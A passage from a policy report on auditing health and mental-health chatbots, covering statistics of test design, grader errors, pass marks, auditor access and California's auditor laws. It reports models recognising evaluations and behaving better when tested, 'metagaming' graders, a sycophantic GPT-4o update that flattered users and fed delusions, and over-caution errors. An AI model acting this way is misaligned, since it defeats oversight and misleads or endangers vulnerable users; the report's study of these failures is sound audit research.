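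Here m is the number of runs per profile, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same profile. ρ is 0 if repeats are no more alike than conversations with different profiles, and 1 if repeats always have the same result. With three runs per profile and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2. The 90 conversations then give as much information as 45 independent ones, and if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.7% instead of 3.3%.

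Kaur warns that this adjustment is only a first approximation for rare failures and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from profile to profile. It gives a lower bound here, but the effect of repetition is still large:

| Design, with no failures | Effective sample | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 profiles, one run each | 90 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
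| 30 profiles, 3 runs each | 45 | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| 30 profiles, 100 runs each | 59 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 profiles, one run each | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the real figure could be higher. Weilnhammer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the scores of repeated runs. That value would reduce the effective sample to 36 and raise the first bound to 8.3%. Their figure combines data from nine chatbots and partly reflects differences between them, so the correlation for any one chatbot may be lower.

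When a test finds failures, the auditor can estimate the margin of error by resampling whole profiles, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does for groups of related test items. This doesn't work when the test finds no failures, because the resamples won't contain any either. *GYROval* (2026), a study of models' cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that common methods for grouped data need about 50 groups and tend to understate the error with fewer. Thirty profiles are too few by that standard. Repeated runs are still worth doing, since a chatbot may answer the same person well twice and badly the third time, but an auditor with money for more conversations should usually spend it on new profiles.

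### Correcting for the grader's errors

An automated grader adds errors of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes. If the auditor knows both, a formula from medical screening corrects the observed rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 90 of 3,000 answers, or 3%, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. That means about 38 answers were real failures, of which the grader caught 31, and the other 59 flags were false alarms. A sensitivity of 0.80 is realistic, given that VERA-MH's graders missed 15% to 23% of the most harmful conversations.

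The correction is very sensitive to specificity when failures are rare. A specificity of 0.99 would give a corrected rate of 2.5%, while 0.97 would give a rate of zero. The auditor has to estimate specificity from answers that clinicians have also marked, and an estimate from a few hundred answers can easily be off by a percentage point.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for including this uncertainty. Suppose clinicians mark 50 answers as failures and 200 as acceptable, and the grader agrees on 40 of the failures and 196 of the acceptable answers. Those results give the sensitivity and specificity used above, but the 95% interval for the chatbot's failure rate runs from 0% to 3.6%. The auditor couldn't tell whether the chatbot meets a limit of 1%, or even 3%.

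Grading more answers automatically hardly helps. With an unlimited number, the top of the interval would fall only to 3.4%, because the uncertainty about the grader would remain. If clinicians marked 2,000 acceptable answers instead of 200, the interval would narrow to between 0.2% and 2.5%.

It would be less work for clinicians to read only 390 answers, made up of all 90 that the grader flagged and a random 300 of the 2,910 it passed. Reading every flagged answer would remove the false alarms. If the clinicians confirmed 31 failures among the flagged answers and found none among the 300, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 29 more failures among the rest. The full sample of 3,000 would then contain between 31 and 60 failures, or 1% to 2%.

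Overall accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a grader is good enough. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a grader that accepts most answers can look accurate while barely distinguishing good answers from bad. In the example, a grader that passed everything would be right 98.7% of the time, while the one that catches four failures in five is right 97.8% of the time. The correction also assumes the clinicians' marks are correct, so when kappa between clinicians is low, the real uncertainty is greater than any of these intervals shows.

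### Where to set the pass mark

An absolute limit, such as a miss rate below 1%, gives users the same protection whichever chatbot they choose and gives operators a fixed target. But the limit means little without a specified test. SIM-VAIL's simulated users try to provoke failures, so a chatbot that fails 1% of the time with them may do much better with the public. A law that set a 1% limit but let the operator choose the test would barely constrain the operator.

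The limit and the evidence required should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur works through a case in which a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. Justifying release would take 915 independent trials without a failure, or 9,204 if the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. Choosing the ratio of 100 is a moral and political judgement that a statistician can't make for the regulator.

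Alternatively, the auditor could require a new version to be no worse than the previous one. Nobody would then have to agree on an acceptable failure rate, and many of the faults in the test and the grader will affect both versions. This comparison is good for catching a decline after an update. California's trigger for a new audit already depends on such a comparison, though the operator makes the comparison.

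Kaur calculates that an auditor comparing two versions needs about 3,679 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1%. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about the same number. With 400 prompts the chance is only 19%, so an operator could run a small test and truthfully report no significant difference. The rule should therefore require the operator to show that any increase in the failure rate is smaller than a stated margin. Even then, ten releases that each added half a percentage point would add five points, so the auditor should also compare each version with a fixed earlier one.

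Testing more subjects raises the chance of a false finding. If an auditor compares two equally good versions on ten independent subjects, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, there is a 40% chance that the new version will look worse on at least one. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this. Auditors also can't tell from the comparison whether a change, such as the drop in persistence that Nepal and colleagues found in newer chatbots, should count as worse.

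The most important comparison for users is between the chatbot and what they would do without it. An imperfect chatbot may be worth having if it does better than a web search. Utah's law uses a licensed therapist as the comparison, but a web search is easier to test. Under a "no worse than a search" rule, the chatbots in the Oxford experiment would have failed on naming a relevant condition, because their users did worse than the control group. On the level of care, their users did no better than the control group, so the result would have depended on the margin allowed.

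However, a low standard of comparison can excuse a bad product. If a search engine gives poor advice about chest pain, an equally poor chatbot would pass. A person with no access to a therapist might be better off with a mediocre chatbot than with nothing, but that is a weak reason to accept a preventable error.

An absolute limit makes the most sense for missed emergencies, where the guidance is settled. Comparison with the previous version is better for catching declines in areas where nobody can yet justify a limit. Studies with people take too long to repeat for every release, so they are most useful for setting the absolute limit.

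### Separate limits for misses and over-caution

Misses and over-caution errors need separate limits and separate sets of test conversations, since a miss can occur only when danger is present. A chatbot that raises an alarm every time would pass the test for misses and fail the one for over-caution.

The limits on misses and over-caution need not be equal, but a generous limit on over-caution may be reasonable only if misses are extremely harmful. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations involve danger, and the law allows a 1% miss rate and a 10% over-caution rate. In 5,000 conversations, a chatbot at both limits would miss one person in danger and give 490 unnecessary refusals or alarms. Many people would accept this if each of the 490 were one extra sentence with a phone number, but they might not if each were a refusal to discuss a bereavement or a call to the police.

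### Whether any law or standard has set a number

None of the American or European laws described earlier sets a maximum rate of wrong answers. The EU's AI Act requires accuracy thresholds for high-risk systems but lets providers choose them.

China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since November 1, 2025, keeps the 90% pass mark for acceptable answers and the 5% limit on needless refusals. It also requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The tester must draw at least 300 questions for each refusal test.

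The standard compares the sample's result with the limit without allowing for chance. With 300 questions, a chatbot with a true refusal rate of 7% on ordinary questions would pass about one time in ten. Coverage of health is a bigger weakness. Only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 need to cover dangers to physical or mental health, so a random draw of 1,000 would include about ten. Even if the chatbot answered all ten acceptably, its true failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 26%.

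The standard also sets no separate threshold for accuracy. Providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, but grossly inaccurate medical answers affect only whether the chatbot meets the overall 90% mark.

*AILuminate* (2025), a voluntary benchmark from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, has a much stricter top grade. It rates a system "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its responses violate the benchmark's rules, a level no system had reached when MLCommons published the benchmark. It covers suicide and self-harm, among other subjects, but not inaccurate medical advice.

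### Pass or fail, or a graded report

A condition of release requires a yes-or-no verdict, and a published pass mark makes it harder for a regulator to favour one company. But a pass alone doesn't show whether the chatbot cleared the mark easily or by one conversation, or which subjects it handled worst. It also gives the operator no reason to improve beyond the mark.

*AILuminate* reports five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. All except Excellent depend on how a system compares with a reference based on two of the safest small open-weight models. A system is Very Good if its violation rate is at most half the reference's, and Poor if it is at least three times the reference's. These grades are easy to understand, and the standard will rise as the reference models improve, but a system's grade can also change when only the reference has changed. The grader's errors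 are large enough that a system's plausible range can cover several grades, so a buyer who prefers a Good system to a Fair one may be relying on noise.

An auditor could avoid much of this by reporting the rates with their ranges and allowing for an unsettled result. With a limit of 1% on misses and 300 independent conversations, each containing a danger, the findings might be:

| Misses in 300 | Plausible miss rate (95% bound at each end) | Finding |
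|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 1% | Within the limit |
| 3 | 0.3% to 2.6% | Unsettled |
| 12 | 2.3% to 6.4% | Over the limit |

Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens after an inconclusive result. If the doubt is about misses, the operator should have to test further before release, since users would otherwise bear the risk. A regulator could more reasonably allow the release if the doubt is about over-caution errors, and require another test soon afterwards.

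Outsiders need the counts behind a verdict, whatever form it takes. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one result that included both the number of failures and the number of trials. It came from the report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would have received a harmful response.

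## Who may audit and what they must be allowed to see

A count such as 3 failures in 300 conversations describes only the version of the chatbot that the auditor could reach. Users may have a different version, and the count doesn't show why the failures happened or whether the operator knew about them. To find out, the auditor needs access that only the operator can give, and relying on the operator makes it harder for the auditor to stay independent.

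### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose an auditor runs 300 conversations in which the user hints at suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot overlooks the hint in 12. What the auditor can learn about those 12 misses depends on the access:

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | The misses happen in the product people use | Their cause |
| Programming interface | The model also misses hints without the app around it, and how often over thousands of runs | The effect of the app's own instructions, filters and memory |
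| System instructions and safety filters | Which part failed, such as a filter that reacts only to plain statements | Whether the operator knew |
| Internal test results | Whether staff found the fault before release, and what they counted as a pass | How often real users meet it |
| Conversation logs | How often it has happened to real users | What happened to those users afterwards |
| Staff | Why the operator released the chatbot anyway | Whatever staff don't know or won't admit |

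System instructions are text, hidden from the user, that the operator puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Safety filters are separate programs that scan messages and can block a reply or display a crisis line.

Anyone with an account can document a dangerous reply from a chatbot, but an auditor needs much more access to conclude that such replies are rare. The auditor has to know which version of the chatbot produced the answers and what instructions and filters it was running with.

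Filters can also hide a weakness in the model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, describes tests of several versions of an OpenAI model, some with the filters off. One early version without filters rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with every safeguard on had refused throughout, so a tester with only the finished product would have missed the weakness. A chatbot's model could likewise fail to refuse harmful requests about suicide, and this would show only when a user's wording got past the filter.

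An auditor can check a company's internal test results. OpenAI's report on two of its models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers a mental health benchmark and tests with simulated users who try to provoke failures. An auditor with access to the conversations and their scores could rerun a sample and see whether the company had described its results fairly.

Conversation logs are the most sensitive of these sources, because people wrote those messages without expecting an auditor to read them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest that auditors examine confidential material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The operator should also remove names from the logs. But the auditor should choose the sample and include conversations that the filters never flagged, since any errors the filters missed will be in those.

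### Why the interface and the app can differ

Most of the tests described so far used programming interfaces. Cantor and colleagues found that chatbots answer the riskiest suicide questions directly far more often through these interfaces than on consumer websites.

One cause of such differences is what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. An operator can alter a model's behaviour without altering the model itself by changing the system instructions, the filters, the memory, or the rules that decide which of several models replies. These changes can apply only to some users or at certain times of day. The resulting error can go in either direction, since a crisis banner may make the app safer than the interface, while the memory of months of intimate conversation may make it less safe.

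Running 3,000 test conversations in the app would take one person 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each, and the operator's terms may forbid automating the work. A sensible compromise is to run them through an interface that the operator has set up exactly like the app, then repeat 300 in the app itself, which takes 100 hours. If the failure rates clearly differ, the auditor should base the verdict on the results from the app.

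The auditor also has to check that the operator hasn't supplied, by mistake or on purpose, a more careful version of the chatbot than the public one. Brundage and colleagues propose comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two versions.

### Four levels of assurance

Researchers have complained about limited access for years. In 2024 Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than questioning a model from outside, because auditors who can examine its inner workings and training records find more failures and explain them better. Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, reported that most outside evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025.

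Their answer is a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions:

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Interface access to several versions, filters on and off; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
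| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's workings; safety records; past incidents; staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

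Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all advanced general-purpose AI and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and several co-authors work for organisations that would gain business if audits became compulsory. Still, the estimates suggest that a $300,000 audit would mostly pay for skilled people, since the VERA-MH suicide test costs about $220 per chatbot.

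The scale only partly suits sensitive domains. It covers emotional dependence and chatbots that facilitate self-harm, but its upper levels mainly add the ability to detect secret training runs and deliberate deception. An auditor checking answers about illness or grief would learn more from logs and filter settings than from the model's internal numbers. A months-long audit at the second level could meet the definition without anyone reading a conversation with a bereaved user, so a law that cited a level would also have to list what the auditor must test.

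California guarantees its child safety auditors access to documents but not to the chatbot itself. This falls short of even the first level. If an operator refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor count the refusal against the operator.

### When the chatbot recognises the test

A language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the situation is improbable or the wording too tidy. OpenAI calls this evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves better than usual, the auditor measures the better behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects later versions always to recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. Digital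 Today, citing OpenAI's own figures, reports that an older model, GPT-5.2, recognised the company's conventional tests 99.72% of the time.

A chatbot's ability to recognise tests can make a clean result uninformative. Suppose a chatbot never fails when it recognises a test, so only the conversations it takes for real are evidence about ordinary use. If it recognises half of 300 test conversations that passed without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. If it recognises 90%, only 30 conversations count and the bound is about 10%. At GPT-5.2's recognition rate, fewer than one would count, and the test would put no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use.

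That is the worst case, because a model may recognise a test and still answer as it always does, and the 99.72% figure may not hold for simulated conversations about illness or grief. But an auditor can't assume the better case. OpenAI wrote of its alignment tests, in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Failed tests are still informative, because a chatbot that gives a dangerous reply when it suspects it is being tested is unlikely to be safer with a real user.

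A model's recognition that it is being tested can also distort the count of over-caution errors. If it infers that the grader wants to see a crisis line, it may add one to a reply about an ordinary sad evening. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario itself.

Models are less likely to recognize more realistic tests. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. Digital Today reports that a later method, which recreates real usage, sharply reduced how often models recognized that they were being tested. Rewriting only the last reply can't show how a whole conversation would have gone with the new model, and OpenAI acknowledges that the original conditions are hard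 to reconstruct. An outside auditor would need conversation logs to use either method.

Auditors could also compare failure rates between conversations in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test and those in which it doesn't. They would need access to the reasoning, and they would miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Mowshowitz believes this has already happened with GPT-6 Astra.

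An operator might recognise the auditor and make the chatbot perform better during the audit. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in a similar way, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. After release, an auditor can guard against this by opening ordinary accounts without telling the operator. This safeguard isn't available before release because there are no ordinary accounts yet.

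### California's registry of auditors

AB 1405 is California's attempt to regulate AI auditors. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open a public registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

AB 1405 covers only audits of controls, the kind that Adam's Law requires. A researcher who samples a chatbot's answers on their own initiative probably doesn't have to register.

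To register, an auditor must list its qualifications, the standards it applies, and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require auditors to pass an examination. It relies on the public to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

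Registered auditors must also follow rules on independence and competence:

- They may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- They may not audit anything they materially designed, built or ran for the operator.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the operator with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
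- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the operator while it lasts.
- The team must have the skills the audit needs, including any specialised expertise.

Earlier versions of the law barred auditors from accepting work with the operator for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law lets auditors start negotiating for a job there the day after they finish, so those who hope to be hired have a reason to be lenient.

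The required report must cover the audit's scope, its results with supporting documents, reasonable ways to fix each deficiency, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The last item could be very useful because an auditor who never saw the chatbot working would have to say so in writing. However, the full report goes to the operator, not the public.

A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies the rules on independence and competence. It also satisfies the rules on the report's contents if the report addresses the required subject matter. The state accountancy board, not the agency, investigates complaints about accountants. This spares accountants two overlapping sets of rules, but it also means that whether an accounting firm is fit to audit a suicide protocol depends on professional standards written largely for other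 work.

The registry, the ban on unregistered auditors and the first child safety audits all share the deadline of January 1, 2029. An operator that wants to meet it will finish its audit in 2028, possibly before any auditor can register. AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rules bind only registered auditors, so they may not apply to most of the first audits unless the agency opens the registry early.

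### SB 813's designated verifiers

SB 813 goes further than registration, but only for companies that choose to use it. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors it designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must account for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor cybersecurity and other faults.

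Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls this framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law expressly does not require a company to hire one of these organisations before releasing an AI system.

Two changes to the bill made a designation mean less. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version defined an audit by results, as an assessment of whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted law instead uses AB 1405's definition, which covers internal controls. A much earlier draft would have given a certified developer a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued over an injury. Now an audit under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The second change was good because a favourable report on paperwork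 should not make it harder for a bereaved family to prove that a chatbot's messages were dangerous.

### Whether there are standards to audit against

At a July 2025 hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, a bill to register third-party AI auditors, "premature". Its witness argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could provide similar confidence in AI. Both statements come from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an automated summary of the hearing.

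The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had raised much the same concern that spring. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that auditing firms and training certificates already existed, largely because New York City had required audits of automated hiring tools. This answer is weak for sensitive domains, because an auditor who can compare how often a hiring tool selects men and women may not be able to judge whether a chatbot answered a suicidal teenager properly.

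The Chamber was right that standards are missing, and the enacted law partly reflects this by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only where "appropriate standards are available". But that isn't a good reason to leave auditors unregulated, because rules on conflicts of interest, records and disclosure are useful even while experts disagree about how a chatbot should answer a grieving widower. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology took a similar position when Newsom signed the bills, telling CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations and calling the laws a first step.

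SB 813 requires working groups to help identify standards, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The bill doesn't mention clinicians, though the agency can invite them.

### When the operator pays, or is a partner

Both California laws let the operator choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 forbids designated organisations to accept payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a motive to please the client. Brundage and colleagues point to other industries where letting companies choose their own auditors caused recurring problems. AI evaluators have a further reason for caution, because an operator that dislikes a report can refuse them access to its next model.

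A small market makes this worse. Other professions often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist firm with $3 million in annual fees would get 20% of that from one $600,000 audit. Insurers could pay instead, or a regulator could collect a levy from all operators and hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues think these arrangements deserve urgent study but do not yet recommend one, since there is little evidence on how well they work.

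A partnership with a developer can compromise an evaluator even if the developer pays no audit fee. Common Sense Media, which rates AI products for their risks to children, announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024 to produce guidance for families. Two years later, the two organizations proposed a California ballot measure together.

There is a reasonable case for such an alliance. Common Sense Media knows a great deal about children and technology, and it got a leading operator to back outside audits. It also kept criticising its partner. In November 2025 it published an assessment, made with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, that found ChatGPT and three rival chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support.

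A group that writes rules with an operator has an interest in showing that those rules work, and parents can't tell whether it softened a finding to protect the relationship. The case against letting it audit that operator therefore doesn't require proof that anyone changed a rating. The groups that opposed the ballot measure would have at least as much reason to object if OpenAI's co-author then audited the company.

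Common Sense Media has no official role as an auditor under Adam's Law. If it applied to be one, AB 1405 would require it to consider whether the partnership could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It isn't obvious how the agency would rule. Common Sense Media could still be a good adviser on test conversations and standards, as long as someone else reached the verdict.

### Who has the clinical skill

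Few organisations can do all of this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised outside evaluators of advanced AI employ only a few hundred people full time. These evaluators have mostly dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models. Accounting firms know how to examine records and manage conflicts of interest, but neither they nor the AI evaluators train staff to judge a chatbot's reply to someone who has just left a violent partner.

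The obvious solution is a mixed team, in which a lead auditor hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole report. "Clinician" is too broad a qualification for those specialists. The right person to judge a conversation may be a psychiatrist if it is about mania, an emergency doctor if it is about chest pain, and a domestic abuse advocate if it is about a controlling husband. Crisis line staff know how callers hint at danger. California's audits also need people who treat children. Studies often lack the right specialists. For example, none of the doctors who rated SIM-VAIL's exchanges was known to be a psychiatrist.

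The workload is manageable: two clinicians could each read all 390 answers in the earlier example in a combined 130 hours, at ten minutes an answer. Finding clinicians without conflicts of interest may be harder. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on the changes it announced in October 2025, and other operators will want the same experts. Anyone who materially helped design a safeguard would be a poor choice to audit it.

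An audit of internal controls might satisfy AB 1405 without involving any subject-matter experts, because AB 1405 requires the expertise that the audit's scope demands. An auditor could argue that checking for the existence of a crisis protocol demands none.

### Testers whom nobody invited

Some faults are easiest for outsiders to find. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over black ones and women over men, and the company's study then confirmed a bias. Uninvited testers need no contract and can publish when they like. They also test the same product everyone else uses, so their results are good evidence about real use.

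Outside auditors often have to break an operator's terms to test a chatbot, for example by giving a false age or trying to get round a safeguard. The operator can then close their accounts or, in principle, sue. American computer crime law is less of a threat than it was, since the Supreme Court read it more narrowly in 2021 and the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. But that policy may not cover accuracy testing, because a wrong answer about a child's fever is not a security flaw in the usual sense, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

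In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues also support such safe harbours, provided testers follow established good practice and remain liable for harm they cause. AB 1405 protects an auditing firm's employees when they report the firm's violations, but neither it nor SB 813 protects uninvited testers. In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general requested protection from retaliation, but the letter couldn't impose it.

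Operators can fairly object to an unconditional promise, because people who want dangerous information could call themselves researchers. In tests about suicide, a convincing message from an invented teenager could also take up a crisis worker's time or bring the police to someone's door. Testers could reduce that risk by giving an independent body a list of their accounts in advance. The operator wouldn't see the list, so it couldn't give those accounts special treatment, but its crisis staff could check with the body before calling emergency services.

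## Checking again after release

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, without changing its name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the update with the August 15 version. In difficult conversations where users show signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%. In conversations about unhealthy emotional dependence, it rose from 51% to 98%. An audit of the August version would have been badly out of date within seven weeks.

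OpenAI built these tests around its models' known failures, so the difference in ordinary use was probably smaller. The company created the tests after August and then ran them on the older version. An auditor who relied on the OpenAI tests available in August would have missed the weakness.

### Why a result goes out of date

A new model or the configuration drift described earlier can change a chatbot's answers after an audit. An answer can also become wrong even if the chatbot doesn't change. If a helpline closes in June, a referral that passed the audit in January will give people a number that no longer works.

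The way people use a chatbot also changes. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test built from the previous year's conversations would have contained too few requests for such advice.

Sometimes a published result is wrong from the start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's health scores on September 3, 2026, and corrected them 19 days later because it had set up the test wrongly. An auditor needs a way to correct a report, and a regulator needs to decide what happens to a release that relied on the uncorrected version.

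### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of an update making sensitive conversations worse is from April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a new version of GPT-4o was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which the model gave encouragement to a user who asked for it while pretending to have an eating disorder.

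OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The combined version did well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

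OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An outside auditor who used the same tests would have passed the update too. To catch the problem, the auditor would have needed a test for excessive agreement, or the authority to act on the experts' unease.

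OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, and to block a release over behaviour problems even if the metrics looked good. In October it added tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both than the October version it replaced. Early measurements from real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but neither was statistically reliable. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating. Outsiders could hardly judge that decision because the company disclosed almost nothing about what the tests contained, as the programmer Simon Willison complained.

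OpenAI now also forecasts problems by having a new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations, the method described earlier for GPT-5.4. It can repeat the measurement after release to check the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of a problem changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time. The forecast was much less useful for small changes, where it beat the assumption of an unchanged rate in only three of nine comparisons, according to the full paper (2026).

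OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used this method to predict that unacceptable mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method. To measure change, an auditor should run the old test and grader alongside any new ones.

### What should trigger a new audit

California's test for a substantial modification, a material change in functionality or performance, leaves a lot to judgement, as three examples show:

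| Change | What could go wrong | Sensible check before release |
|---|---|---|
| The operator replaces the model | Any answer could get worse | A full response audit |
| A new instruction tells the chatbot to keep replies short | It drops warnings, or stops asking whether the user is safe | A short standard test, then a full audit if the results are worse |
| The chatbot remembers six months of conversations instead of one | It encourages dependence, or treats an old crisis as a current one | Tests on accounts with a long history |

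The memory change is the easiest to overlook, because a test that starts each conversation with a blank account would miss it. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT now keeps short notes about signs of serious danger for a limited time and uses them in later conversations. In tests about suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39%, though OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes, which could make the chatbot treat an ordinary question as a warning sign.

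California's law requires memory of past conversations to be off by default for children, but it doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory. Notes like OpenAI's could therefore affect a child's conversations even with memory off, so auditors should test the notes in children's conversations with memory off.

Requiring a full audit for every change would be expensive and slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. At $300,000 each, the low end of the estimate for a basic audit, five audits would cost $1.5 million, and each would take weeks. The requirement could also prolong harm, since OpenAI's quickest repair in April 2025 was to change an instruction, and waiting for an audit would have left the bad version in use. Operators should be free to make urgent repairs or restore an earlier version immediately, as long as someone tests the result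 within days.

A trigger that is too high would let harmful updates through. California's condition for an early audit is a risk assessment that finds an increased risk. OpenAI's April 2025 update would probably not have met it, because the company's tests looked good and it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

A better rule would require a full audit for every new model and every major change to memory, and a short test for everything else. With 400 conversations on each version, an auditor would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5%. The test would cost about $440 per version at VERA-MH's prices. It would often miss smaller increases, so it should compare each new version with the last one that had a full audit.

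### Twenty thousand real conversations

Testing updates doesn't show how a chatbot treats its actual users. To study this, Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They drew 10,000 at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data.

The chatbot Ash has two layers of protection. It can give crisis resources, and separate software scans the user's messages and displays a crisis banner when it detects a risk. The researchers ran an automated grader four times on every conversation to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the grader had flagged and the scanning software had not, and a third settled disagreements.

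| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Grader runs needed to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the grader flagged | 576 | 224 |
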